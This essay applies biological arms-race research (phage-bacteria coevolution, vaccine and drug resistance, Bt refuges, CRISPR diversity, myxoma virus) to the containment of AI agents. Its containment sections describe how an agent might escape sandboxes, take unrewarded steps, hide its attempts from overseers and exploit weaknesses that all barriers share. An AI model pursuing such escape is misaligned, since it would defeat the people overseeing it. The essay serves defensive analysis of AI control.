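| High | Both sides keep their ranges as narrow as possible |
| Lower | Both settle at an intermediate range, or several types coexist |
| Lower still | Ranges widen and narrow in cycles |
| Low | Both sides widen their ranges to the maximum |

So moderately high costs can produce a stable state, while somewhat lower costs make the contest cycle. The model went through the same outcomes in the same order when costs stayed fixed but less crowding let populations grow. In larger populations, hosts meet parasites more often, so resistance is more useful. Rich medium both lowers the cost of resistance and increases the number of bacteria, so the experiment could not separate the two effects.

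An earlier study of the same populations missed the change because it measured each population as a whole, and found only that nutrients sped up the race. A few phages that infect almost everything can make a whole population look highly infective, even as most of its members become more specialised. A containment team that pooled its results across many copies of an agent could make the same mistake.

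### Soil, mixing and the value of defence

Soil is harsher than broth for resistant bacteria. Gómez and Buckling (2011) put *P. fluorescens* and its phage into soil with other soil microbes. The bacteria and phage adapted to each other quickly, but the bacteria resisted phages from their own time better than earlier or later ones, which is the pattern of fluctuation.

*Evolution outside the lab*, Waters's news report on the study, describes bacteria in soil that lost their resistance to the original phage while gaining resistance to current ones. In test tubes, though, bacteria tend to keep their old defences. The geneticist Rotem Sorek, who was not involved in the study, suggested that bacteria in soil cannot keep theirs because they also have to find food and compete with other organisms. Gómez and Buckling similarly concluded that resistance reduces bacteria's fitness in soil enough to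 prevent high levels of it from evolving.

Yet the burden of a defence matters only relative to the harm it prevents. In *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015) brought bacteria and phages together more often, which increased the harm that a defence could prevent. They left some trays of soil alone, stirred others once a day, and continually shook a third set of cultures, which were a mixture of soil and water. Each treatment had six populations with phages and six without. The team sampled them after 4, 9 and 14 days and ran a time-shift test.

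In both the undisturbed and the stirred soil, bacteria from day 9 resisted phages from day 9 best, so the contest was fluctuating. In the shaken cultures, resistance and infectivity both increased over time, as in an arms race. Daily stirring evidently wasn't enough to cause one. But the shaken cultures were also kept in small bottles instead of trays, and the team moved half of each culture to fresh soil and water about every five days.

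Simulations by Gómez and colleagues support their explanation. When infection was fairly unlikely, mixing pushed the hosts from fluctuation towards escalation, and the team found no conditions in which it did the reverse. When infection was likely enough, the hosts escalated with or without mixing. A defence whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits when attacks are rare may be worth having when they are frequent, as with the reed warblers and their cuckoos.

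The same team also added nutrients, which make resistance less of a burden for bacteria, to soil without extra mixing. The contest kept fluctuating instead of becoming an arms race. Bacteria became more numerous and more resistant, while phages became scarcer. *The Impact of Resource Availability on Bacterial Resistance to Phages in Soil* likewise found that nutrients raised the bacteria's resistance but not the phages' infectivity. The likeliest explanation is that making defence less of a burden leads to escalation only if the attackers can counter it, and the phages in soil did not.

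These experiments all used one strain of bacterium and one phage, so other pairs might behave differently. The 2025 review includes some independent evidence from *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people. Some of its phages attach to its pili, hair-like structures that help it move, and these phages produced fluctuation. Losing pili protects the bacterium from them but impairs its movement. Phages that attach to molecules in its outer coat produced arms races instead. A second study of the same strain, with two phages, gave similar results.

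When researchers used five phages against *P. aeruginosa* at once, the contest shifted from fluctuation to an arms race because more phages made resistance more valuable. But defending against several phages can also place a greater burden on the bacteria. In *P. fluorescens*, resistance to a varied set of phages rose quickly and then declined, perhaps because the burden of resisting them all was too great.

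Some defences seem to have no drawbacks. Dennehy lists many studies that found that resistance reduces fitness and a few that did not, and suspects that laboratory conditions hid the drawback in the exceptions. One bacterium that infects plants becomes resistant to a phage by losing its pili, and in the laboratory it grows just as well without them. In the wild it would probably do badly, because it uses pili to cling to leaves.

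Researchers can look for hidden burdens of phage resistance by removing the phages. If resistance is a burden, bacteria should lose it once they no longer need it. According to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, some resistant bacteria did become susceptible again after the phages were gone, but *E. coli* resistant to phage T6 had not done so after 45,000 generations. Resistance may have been only a slight burden to these bacteria, or they may have had no easy way to lose it.

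### When attack costs too much

The defender's costs alone don't stop an attacker from escalating, so the attacker needs its own reason to stop. In the invented contest, an attacker that can increase *a* for free will keep doing so, and the defender's rising costs only make breaches more frequent.

Suppose a breach is worth 20 to the attacker and an attack of strength a costs it 5a². More attack then costs 10a per unit and brings in 20p, where p is the probability of a breach. If the defender's costs are still 2.5d², the contest settles with attack at about 0.24, defence at about 2.4 and a breach probability of about 0.12. Neither side can then gain by changing its own level. The defender is slightly worse protected than it was against no attack, but it no longer has to keep improving.

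A phage that evolves to infect more types of bacteria usually grows more slowly as a result. The 2025 review describes an experiment in which researchers adapted a phage to strains of *E. coli* that it could not previously infect. The phage adapted more slowly when they included more strains, and a phage adapted to two new strains ended up fitter than one adapted to three.

Escalation can also become less burdensome for the attacker. In a twelve-day experiment with the bacterium *P. fluorescens*, phages that coevolved with the bacteria generally came to infect a wider range of them but grew more slowly. When the researchers alternated the phages between coevolving bacteria and the original strain, some became more infective without growing more slowly. If the burden of escalating is all that holds an attacker back, the defence depends on the attacker never finding a less burdensome method.

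### When no further moves are available

A contest can also stop because one side can't counter the other's latest move, whatever resources it is willing to commit. In 1985 Lenski and Levin argued that contests between bacteria and phages normally end this way. A bacterium can become resistant by losing or changing the molecule that a phage attaches to, and many mutations will do that. The phage then has to attach to the changed molecule or to a different one, and very few mutations make either possible.

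Dennehy reports a calculation for a 15-millilitre vessel with a million phages in each millilitre. A phage able to infect the resistant bacteria would appear in the whole population at a rate of 0.000016 per hour, so the average wait would be 62,500 hours, or a little over seven years. Experiments of this kind usually last weeks or months. *The Zoetrope effect in phage evolution*, a more recent review, still describes victory for the bacteria as a common outcome in pure laboratory cultures.

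The experiment with T3 and seven vessels shows the imbalance in the genes. All seven of the first resistant bacteria had probably disabled the same enzyme. Some had lost or gained pieces of its gene, one had a premature stop signal, and others had a single harmful substitution. The phages overcame this first resistance in all seven vessels, but always through a change to the same amino acid at the tip of the tail fibre.

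The bacteria then evolved a second resistance, which the phages had not overcome by the end of the 30-day experiment. Perry and colleagues sequenced two of these bacteria. In one, a mutation had probably disabled a protein that the phage needed to copy its DNA but the bacterium could live without. The other had lost a stretch of DNA containing three of the genes for its surface molecules.

Phages that can no longer overcome bacterial resistance don't always go extinct. In many such experiments, a small number survived alongside a large population of resistant bacteria. Dennehy thinks the most likely explanation is that some susceptible bacteria were protected by living in films on the vessel walls. When Schrag and Mittler prevented these films from forming, the phages died out. A low level of infection can therefore persist where some susceptible bacteria are sheltered, even after the arms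 race has ended in the rest of the population.

A lack of moves doesn't have to be permanent either. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* suggests that the early experiments may have exaggerated the phages' difficulty. They used an old laboratory strain of *E. coli* with defective surface molecules, and phages that had specialised on it. More recent isolates from the wild have kept adapting to each other for longer. In one six-month experiment, a marine bacterium and its phage went through at least four rounds of adaptation. *P. fluorescens* and its phage also continue their contest, even though the bacterium has the advantage that Lenski and Levin described, since it can gain broad resistance through a single mutation while the phage needs several.

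Phage lambda provides the clearest case of a contest that restarted. It normally enters *E. coli* through a protein called LamB, and the bacteria can resist it by making much less of that protein. In some experiments, the bacteria would have seemed safe until lambda evolved the ability to use a different protein, OmpF. The bacteria then changed OmpF, or a set of inner proteins that the phage's DNA has to pass through, and a long arms race followed.

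A contest can look equally quiet under any of the three brakes, but a different event releases each one. More resources can put a defence within reach, a more efficient method can revive an attack that took too much effort, and a rare innovation can restart a contest in which the attacker had no moves left. To tell the brakes apart, researchers can search for stronger types that remain rare. Finding them, as in the long experiment with *P. fluorescens*, suggests that the burden of further escalation is holding the contest back. Finding none suggests a lack of moves, though the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

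### The price of restrictions and of attempts

A team containing an agent should first find out how much useful work each added restriction prevents, and whether the next one will prevent more than the last. Teams will usually start with the restrictions that interfere least with the agent's work, so they may underestimate how much later ones will interfere. They should measure this on the agent's real work, because a restriction can look harmless in a test that never calls for the ability it removes. It also matters who bears the loss, since a team under pressure to deliver results may loosen a limit even when it could tolerate the lost work. The team should also find out whether the agent loses anything by trying harder to get out. An attempt may use up time or computing power that the agent needs for its task, or lead the team to stop or retrain it. If the agent loses nothing when attempts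 fail, only the defenders have a reason to stop escalating. If the agent has stopped getting out, the team should ask whether it now loses too much by trying or just hasn't found the next way out, because a more capable successor might find it quickly.

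## Choose defences that are hard to adapt to

People who develop medicines or pest-resistant crops can choose a defence before the attacker encounters it. This makes their contests with germs and insects a closer parallel to containment than any arms race in nature. They can look for defences that leave the attacker few useful ways to adapt, instead of waiting for it to run out of options. Some of the defences they chose failed within a few years, while others have lasted for decades.

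### Why vaccines outlast drugs

Six years after penicillin came into use, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. The vast majority of antimicrobial drugs have followed a similar course. Vaccines also put germs under heavy pressure to adapt, yet most human vaccines still protect people decades after they were introduced. Smallpox died out without ever producing a strain that could spread among vaccinated people.

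Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, attribute the difference to vaccines acting before germs have multiplied and leading the immune system to attack many targets on the germ at once. Whether the germ is a bacterium or a virus can't explain the difference, because viruses quickly evolve resistance to antiviral drugs and several kinds of bacteria have never overcome the vaccine against them.

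Doctors usually prescribe a drug once the patient feels ill. By then, the few germs that started the infection have multiplied into a large and varied population. Suppose one germ in a million has a mutation that makes it resistant. A population of a billion then contains about a thousand resistant germs, while a population of ten thousand has only a 1 per cent chance of containing even one. Vaccination keeps the population small. In monkeys, it cut the amount of measles virus at least a thousandfold, and in rodents it cut the peak number of tuberculosis bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

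Early action also makes it harder for resistance to spread. If treatment starts when a patient is already infectious, a slightly resistant germ survives a little longer and has more time to infect someone else. If the defence acts early enough, the germs never become numerous enough to infect anyone, so slight resistance doesn't help them spread.

The HIV drug zidovudine shows that when a drug is used can affect whether resistance evolves. When doctors gave it alone to infected patients, it routinely led to resistance. Health workers who took it just after an accidental exposure had about a fifth of the usual risk of infection, and an infection that never takes hold cannot evolve resistance. But if resistant germs are already circulating, preventive treatment helps them spread by removing their competitors.

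A drug often blocks a single step in a germ's chemistry, while a vaccine typically exposes the immune system to several of the germ's proteins, each with several places where antibodies can attach. After a tetanus booster, one person may have about 100 different antibodies against the toxin, and another will have a different set. A germ that evaded one person's antibodies might therefore fail in the next person.

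The best evidence that the number of targets matters comes from laboratory experiments that varied it. Influenza viruses readily evolve resistance to a single type of antibody, but much less often when they face several types at once. Measles and polio viruses can also escape single antibodies, although neither has overcome its vaccine.

Kennedy and Read then examined the vaccines that germs have at least partly overcome.

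| Germ | What the vaccine lacked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marek's disease virus, in chickens | Early action | Vaccinated birds stayed healthy but still spread the virus, which overcame two generations of vaccine |
| *Yersinia ruckeri*, in farmed salmon and trout | Independent targets | A single mutation was enough to evade many immune responses, and this happened separately in four lineages |
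| Pneumococcus | Independent targets | A type covered by the vaccine acquired DNA from a type that was not, and so changed its whole outer coat |
| Hepatitis B virus | Several targets | Protection depends almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids, which single mutations can alter |
| Whooping cough bacterium | Both, in part | Newer vaccines contain fewer of its proteins and may not prevent infection, and strains without one of those proteins have spread |

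Most of these vaccines remained useful after resistance appeared. The exceptions fit the explanation well, but they are a weak test of it because there are few of them and Kennedy and Read already knew the outcomes. Vaccines may also look durable because developers have succeeded mainly against germs that change little. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and influenza vaccines need regular updates because the virus keeps changing even where nobody is vaccinated. Kennedy and Read concede that this bias may exist, but suggest that their two features would explain it too.

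A fairer test would be to predict, before people start using the vaccines, which ones will fail. Kennedy and Read (2020) proposed doing this with samples that COVID-19 vaccine trials were already collecting (*Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*).

### Three drugs against HIV

Combining drugs can give them one of the advantages of a vaccine. Combined HIV treatment fails less often because a single virus needs several specific mutations to resist it, according to *Multiple independent origins of a protease inhibitor resistance mutation* (Kapoor, Shapiro and colleagues, 2008).

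Some round, invented numbers show how powerful this could be. Suppose that an infected person produces 10 billion new viruses a day, and that one in 100,000 has a mutation that defeats a given drug. If the mutations are independent, the chance that a new virus has all of them is

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

| Drugs | Chance that a new virus resists them all | Expected number of such viruses |
|---|---|---|
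| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 a day |
| 2 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 a day |
| 3 | 1 in a million billion | 1 in about 270 years |

The third drug turns a daily event into one that the patient will almost certainly never experience. But the calculation assumes that no single mutation makes the virus resistant to more than one drug, and that a virus resistant to only one or two of the drugs cannot multiply.

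Suppose instead that one virus in 100 million has a change that defeats all three drugs, perhaps by keeping them out of the cell. If c is the chance of this shared escape, the total becomes

p = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

The patient now produces about 100 fully resistant viruses a day. Nearly all of them come from c, so adding a fourth drug with the same weakness would make almost no difference. The combination would fail even if each drug were excellent on its own.

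The second assumption fails if the virus can acquire resistance one step at a time, because three fairly likely events then replace one that should have taken centuries. For example, if the patient misses doses, a virus that resists one drug may be able to multiply slowly. Once there are 10 million copies of it, about 100 will also resist a second drug. When those have grown to 10 million, about 100 will resist all three.

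This seems to happen in real patients. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* notes that treatment often fails when the virus has only one resistance mutation and two of the three drugs still work against it. The combination may then help mainly by keeping the virus population small, so that fewer mutations occur. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* reports that mutations also tend to appear in a particular order. In patients on one common type of triple therapy, viruses with a single resistance mutation nearly always resisted the drug 3TC, and differences in mutation rates did not explain why.

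Combination therapy has still greatly improved treatment for patients who take every dose. But the multiplied figure is the best case. The real risk depends mostly on shared weaknesses and on whether partial resistance helps the virus.

### Bt crops and refuges

Since 1996 farmers have planted maize, cotton and other crops that make insect-killing proteins, using genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. A field of Bt cotton exposes every caterpillar in it to the toxin all season, which strongly selects for resistance. Some early models predicted resistance in as little as three years.

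Biologists planned for resistance from the start. According to *Towards evolutionary predictions*, they chose toxins to which resistance was rare and recessive, so an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene, one from each parent, to survive. They then combined a high dose with a refuge. *Field-Evolved Resistance in Corn Earworm to Cry Proteins* describes a high dose as enough toxin to kill nearly all insects with one copy of the gene. A refuge is an area of plants without the toxin, where ordinary insects can survive and breed.

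Suppose there are 100 million caterpillars, 95 million on the Bt crop and 5 million in the refuge, and one in a thousand copies of the gene is the resistant version. On the crop, about 95 caterpillars have two resistant copies and about 190,000 have one. If the dose is high, only the 95 survive. They become moths among 5 million from the refuge, so nearly all of them mate with susceptible partners. Their offspring have one resistant copy each, and the crop kills those that feed on it.

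| Strategy | Share of gene copies that are resistant, one generation later |
|---|---|
| High dose and refuge | 0.102% |
| Lower dose that spares insects with one copy, and refuge | 1.9% |
| High dose without a refuge | 100% |

Resistance barely increases with a high dose and a refuge. With the lower dose, it becomes 19 times as common in one generation, because the 190,000 insects with one copy survive too. Without a refuge, the high dose leaves only about 100 insects alive, but they are all resistant and can mate only with one another. These figures assume that every insect in the refuge survives and that all the moths mix freely. Even so, they show why a stronger defence can fail faster if nothing else changes.

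*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) compares resistance in the pink bollworm, a caterpillar that feeds mainly on cotton, across the world's three largest cotton producers. In India, where refuges were scarce, the insect became resistant to two toxins in less than ten years. In China, resistance rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more common. In the United States, farmers relied on refuges for the first ten years and the insect never became resistant. A programme in Arizona then released 11.4 billion sterile moths between 2006 and 2014, so that any resistant survivors would probably mate without leaving offspring. The government declared the pink bollworm eradicated in 2018.

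The worldwide record is mixed. Tabashnik's team counts as one case the response of one pest species to one Bt toxin in one country. A case becomes one of practical resistance when more than half the insects in some population are resistant and the crop has become less effective in the field. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) covers the first 25 years:

| Outcome by 2020 | Cases |
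|---|---|
| No loss of susceptibility | 30 |
| Early warning: some resistance, but the crop still works | 17 |
| Practical resistance | 26 |

In 2005, there had been only three cases of practical resistance to Bt crops. Tabashnik's August 2024 update counted 30 among 80 cases. *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at 35 or more by April 2026. These cases involve 11 species in eight countries. Farmers have been planting more Bt crops in more places and for longer, so the rise doesn't mean that each new crop fails sooner than the last. But neither the toxins nor the planning made resistance unlikely everywhere.

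Refuges can slow resistance even when conditions are poor. Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, followed another cotton pest in northern China for 15 years. A mutation that protects insects even if they carry only one copy rose from 0.1 per cent of gene copies in 2006 to 10 per cent in 2016. In 2020 it was still at 10 per cent, although the team had expected it to keep spreading quickly.

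Over the same period, farmers had for economic reasons replaced much of their cotton with maize and other crops that don't make the toxin. The effective share of refuges rose from an average of 66 per cent in 2007–2015 to 85 per cent in 2016–2019. In the team's simulations, the mutation passed 75 per cent by 2007 if refuges had no effect. With all the refuges included, it reached 13 per cent in 2020, close to the observed figure. Changes in insecticide spraying didn't explain the halt.

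Guan and colleagues suggest that the contest may have reached an equilibrium, with the mutation's advantage on Bt cotton balancing its disadvantage elsewhere. Four years is a short time to establish that, and a new mutation with a smaller disadvantage could upset the balance. Other researchers linked the shift away from cotton to more moths, more spraying and greater losses in the other crops.

Seed companies have also put two or more toxins into the same plant, much as doctors combine HIV drugs. Tabashnik compares two countries that did this with cotton. Australia required 70 per cent refuges while its cotton had only one toxin, then switched completely to two-toxin cotton in 2004. Its main pests were still susceptible to both toxins more than a decade later. The United States required refuges of as little as 4 per cent. Resistance to the original toxin appeared there in 2002. Farmers grew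 one-toxin cotton alongside two-toxin cotton for eight years, and the local pest became resistant to both toxins.

The two countries had different pest species and different refuges, so the comparison can't show how much harm the overlap did. Experiments with bacteria can separate these influences.

### Diverse immunity and the extinction of viruses

Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which stores short pieces of viral DNA, known as spacers, in the bacterium's genome. If a virus with a matching sequence enters, the bacterium recognises that sequence and cuts it. The virus can escape with a single mutation in the matching stretch, so CRISPR looks easy for viruses to overcome.

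So it was surprising that a virus died out within five days in cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with working CRISPR, but persisted for the full 30 days in all six cultures without it. In *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016) suspected that the reason was the variety of spacers, the pieces of the virus that the bacteria had stored. Different bacteria had different spacers, so a mutation that got the virus past one bacterium's spacer didn't help it infect a neighbour with a different one.

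To test this, they grew 48 resistant clones either separately or in mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48. Each clone appeared equally often at every level of diversity, so the more diverse mixtures did not contain better bacteria on average. Every culture also included a competitor that resisted the virus by altering its own surface.

When the clones grew separately, the virus remained abundant in 44 of 48 cultures and evolved a way past the clone's immunity in 43, all within two days. In mixtures, this happened less often as the number of clones rose. The team found no escape mutants in mixtures of 24 or 48 clones, and the virus died out quickly in every mixture of 48.

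A mixture of many clones is also more likely to include one that the virus can't overcome, and that clone, rather than variety itself, might have explained the result. So van Houte and colleagues compared the mixtures with the best of their member clones grown separately. The mixtures still did better, with a growth advantage of about 50 per cent over the surface-altered bacteria they competed with.

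The arithmetic comes from Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*. Suppose that a share f of the bacteria is resistant and divided equally among n types, and that a virus has escape mutations against i of them. If R₀ is the number of new infections that each infection would cause in a fully susceptible population, the number it causes here is

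R = R₀ × [(1 − f) + f × i/n]

This leaves out any disadvantage of the mutations and assumes that the bacteria are well mixed. The virus can spread only if R is above 1. With R₀ at 2.5 and 90 per cent of bacteria resistant, the results are:

| Resistant types | No escape mutations | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.50 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

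With one or two types, a single mutation lets the virus spread. With four types, a virus with one mutation still dies out, so it would usually need to gain a second before then to spread. With eight types, even two mutations are not enough. Each mutation gives the virus some benefit in every case, but beyond a certain diversity the benefit is too small to keep the virus going until the next mutation occurs.

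Chabas and colleagues tested the prediction with one, two, four or eight resistant clones, using 96 small cultures for each number. Half the bacteria in each culture were susceptible, so the virus always multiplied. It evolved escape mutations less often as the number of resistant clones rose. Introducing more viruses at the start made escape more likely.

They also found that escape was most likely when an intermediate share of the bacteria was resistant. If few are resistant, a virus gains little by overcoming their resistance. If nearly all are, the virus can't reproduce enough to generate many mutations. In between, the virus can reproduce and mutate in the susceptible bacteria, and mutants that can also infect the resistant ones have a large advantage. A partial defence can therefore give an attacker the best conditions for adapting.

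The next question was whether different defences work better in different bacteria or together in the same one. Gandon, Guillemet and colleagues (2024), in *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, used two spacers, A and B, in the bacterium *Streptococcus thermophilus*. Each of their cultures was 90 per cent resistant, but they arranged the spacers differently:

- **Mixing:** half the resistant bacteria had A and half had B.
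- **Pyramiding:** all the resistant bacteria had both.
- **Combining:** half had both and half had only one.

A virus needs two mutations at once to infect bacteria with both spacers. In earlier measurements, the rate of a single escape mutation was about 2.8 in 10 million per replication, so the rate for two at once is about 8 in 100 trillion. In a mixed culture, either mutation alone lets the virus infect half of the resistant bacteria, and the virus can acquire the other mutation while it multiplies.

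As expected, viruses escaped least often from the pyramid. They escaped most often from the mixture, though combining did no better than mixing for one of the two spacers. Viruses that could overcome both spacers also appeared most often in the mixed cultures, even though no bacterium there had both. Gandon and colleagues call the bacteria with one spacer a "stepping stone" to double escape and cite similar results from broccoli plants with one or two Bt toxins.

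Some older models recommended mixing because it can prevent viruses with several escape mutations from taking over in the long run. Those models left out chance and changes in population size, so they could not represent a virus dying out before it acquired the second mutation. Diversity is still useful, but a defender with only a few different defences does better to stack them than to spread them out.

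All these results depend on the virus having to overcome each spacer separately. When van Houte and colleagues gave their virus a gene that disables CRISPR, the virus persisted no matter how many clones were in the mixture, because all the spacers rely on the same machinery. Bacteria can also be too uniform for the effect to appear. *S. thermophilus* tends to evolve less varied spacers, and *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race* describes it coexisting with its virus for many generations while both improved.

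The attacker's diversity also affects which defence evolves. *The effect of phage genetic diversity on bacterial resistance evolution* reports that a more varied virus population led more *P. aeruginosa* bacteria to change their surface instead of relying on CRISPR. The virus still died out by the sixth day.

### Conditions for a durable defence

In medicine, farming and the laboratory, a defence is hard to adapt to when attackers get few attempts before it acts, must get past several independent barriers, gain nothing from getting past only some of them, and face defenders that differ from one another. These conditions reinforce one another. In Kennedy and Read's model, early action and multiple targets together delayed resistance much more than either did alone, because a small population produces few mutants of any kind and hardly any with several rare mutations at once.

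Sometimes one condition makes up for the lack of another. Large refuges slowed resistance in northern China even though a single copy of the resistance gene was enough to protect an insect. But adding defences gradually can undermine the condition that partial success brings no reward. If a defender adds each new barrier only after the last one fails, the attacker can solve them one at a time.

It is particularly hard to tell from a design whether two defences are independent. When researchers bred moths for resistance to the Bt toxin Cry1Ac, the moths became 50 times as resistant to it and 53 times as resistant to another Bt toxin, Cry2Ab, even though the two toxins attach to different molecules in an insect's gut. The moths had not become resistant by changing the place where Cry1Ac attaches, so the different attachment sites did not help.

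Wang and colleagues looked for the same problem in the corn earworm. They selected five strains for resistance to a newer toxin, Vip3Aa, and tested them against older ones. On average, the strains were no more resistant to the older toxins than ordinary insects were, but individual results ranged from about one seventeenth to 65 times normal resistance. The strains may have inherited some of this resistance from their wild ancestors, despite repeated crossing with susceptible insects. Even so, a strain could have overcome several defences at once without the average showing it.

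Barriers can also work better together than multiplication predicts. Wang and colleagues tested a strain resistant to three toxins, giving each toxin or combination to 64 caterpillars. At the higher of two doses, 58, 45 and 63 caterpillars survived the toxins separately. If the toxins acted independently, the number surviving all three should have been

64 × (58/64) × (45/64) × (63/64) ≈ 40

Only nine survived. The effect was weaker at the lower dose, where 18 survived instead of the expected 28. The team also hasn't shown that it occurs in the field. A defender should therefore measure how barriers perform together, because the combination may be weaker or stronger than their separate results suggest.

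### An attacker that can plan

A containment team could keep the number of attempts low by stopping an agent the first time it tries to cross a limit, if the team notices failed attempts. It could also put several barriers around every agent from the start, although barriers that rely on the same software or staff may share a weakness. Resetting the sandbox after each run would remove some of the reward for getting partway, unless the agent or its successor keeps what it has learned. Diversity among sandboxes would make a way out harder to reuse, but it offers less protection than it gives bacteria. A virus that can infect only one type of bacterium in 48 may die out, but an agent needs to get out of only one sandbox in 48 to escape. Refuges have no clear counterpart, because they work through mating. The biggest difference is that the agent has foresight. A virus can't deliberately keep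 a useless mutation that will become valuable after two more, but an agent that reasons ahead can take several steps that bring no immediate benefit, hold back when an attempt would reveal it, and search for a weakness that all the barriers share. A team that measures how often each barrier fails against unplanned attempts and multiplies the results may therefore greatly underestimate the probability that a planned attempt succeeds.

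## Decide whether a stable breach rate is safe enough

An arms race can settle at a level that does great harm. In the running-speed model, for example, predators could keep catching 71 per cent of the prey they attacked. A prey species can often make up for such losses, but a containment team may be unable to recover from even one breach.

The belief that parasites and hosts gradually stop harming each other makes stability seem safer than it is. Myxoma virus infections in European rabbits provide a test of that belief on two continents.

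### Myxoma virus in Australia

Myxoma virus comes from South America, where it gives a local forest rabbit a harmless skin tumour. Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus between animals on their mouthparts. In the European rabbit, the same virus causes myxomatosis, which swells the head and eyelids, suppresses the immune system and usually kills.

European rabbits had been spreading across Australia since 1859, and by 1950 there were probably hundreds of millions of them. As Kerr, Liu and colleagues recount in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (2015), early attempts to control them with myxoma virus failed, partly because researchers had tried it in dry country without mosquitoes to carry it. Between March and November 1950, researchers infected wild rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley. The virus spread poorly and seemed to die out, but it reappeared in December. Over the summer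 it spread across much of south-eastern Australia, helped by floods in which mosquitoes bred. It killed about 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected, and some places lost nearly all their rabbits.

Slightly milder strains soon began to replace the original. To track the change, researchers infected small groups of laboratory rabbits, which had no history of the disease, and graded each strain by how many it killed and how quickly.

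| Grade | Laboratory rabbits killed | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the released strain) | More than 99% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3 | 70–95% | 17–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | Less than 50% | Not measured |

Grade 1 strains quickly became rare. Grade 3 became the most common and stayed so for about 30 years. The virus's virulence (the harm it does to its host) had fallen and then stabilised, but it still killed most of the laboratory rabbits it infected.

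### Why the mildest strains did not win

A mosquito can pass on the virus only if the rabbit's skin contains enough of it. Grade 1 strains reached that level fast but killed the rabbit soon afterwards. Grade 4 strains stayed above that level for much longer. The rabbit's immune system quickly controlled the grade 5 strain that researchers tested, so few mosquitoes passed it on.

According to *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination*, the theorists Anderson and May used the rabbit data to show that the virus does best at an intermediate virulence. A more virulent strain would infect a rabbit for longer if the rabbit stayed alive, but it is also more likely to kill the rabbit. Let α be the daily rate at which infected rabbits die of the disease and γ the rate at which they recover. Ignoring other deaths, an infection lasts on average

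1/(α + γ) days,

and the share of infected rabbits that die is α/(α + γ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ = 0.0004/α, so that rabbits recover faster from milder strains, and that each infected rabbit infects one other every five days.

| Daily death rate (α) | Daily recovery rate (γ) | Average infection | Rabbits killed | New infections from each rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 9.6 days | 96% | 1.9 |
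| 4% | 1% | 20 days | 80% | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2% | 25 days | 50% | 5.0 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 11.8 days | 6% | 2.4 |

The strain that kills half its hosts spreads best. A much milder one would be better for the rabbits but worse for the virus.

Resistance changes which strain spreads best. Suppose rabbits evolve a stronger immune response, which halves the death rate from every strain and speeds up recovery to match. The strain that kills 4 per cent of ordinary rabbits a day now kills 2 per cent of resistant ones, so it spreads best. It kills 80 per cent of laboratory rabbits overall but only 50 per cent of wild ones. Tests in laboratory rabbits would show a more dangerous virus, even though as many wild rabbits die as before.

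This probably explains why grade 3 strains were the most common in the wild, although grade 4 strains spread best among laboratory rabbits. Wild rabbits were becoming resistant. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers took rabbits from successive generations that had not yet caught the disease and infected them all with the same strain. Over seven annual outbreaks, the share that died fell from 90 to 26 per cent.

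### A new form of the disease

Systematic testing of the virus's virulence stopped in the early 1980s, but later tests by Kerr's team showed that the arms race between virus and rabbit had continued. *Next step in the ongoing arms race between myxoma virus* (2017) compares the released strain with viruses from the 1950s and the 1990s in laboratory rabbits without resistance. Unlike the 1950s viruses, most of those from the 1990s caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system that resembled septic shock. Penn State's *Viruses up their game in arms race with immune system* describes rabbits that had no fever and few of the usual skin lesions, but died of massive bacterial infections.

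*Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* reports similar deaths from recent British viruses. These viruses descend from a different strain, which a French landowner released in 1952, and share almost no mutations with the Australian ones. The two lineages evolved separately but came to cause much the same disease, which suggests a common cause, and resistance had spread among the rabbits in both countries.

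*Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) describes later tests of viruses collected between 2012 and 2015. Some killed every laboratory rabbit they infected, while others were much milder. One of the deadliest caused rapid collapse in all six ordinary rabbits and in 11 of 12 from a line that turned out to be partly resistant.

Claims that the virus has become deadlier need qualifying, though. Viruses from the 1990s killed about half or fewer of the wild rabbits from that decade, while most of those infected with the original strain recovered easily. The virus had roughly kept up with the rabbits' growing resistance rather than overtaken it. Kerr and colleagues also doubt that the old and new virulence grades are comparable, because bacteria play a larger part in the new disease. Antibacterial drugs extended survival from 11.7 to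 16.1 days in rabbits infected with one 1990s virus, but made no difference in those infected with the original strain.

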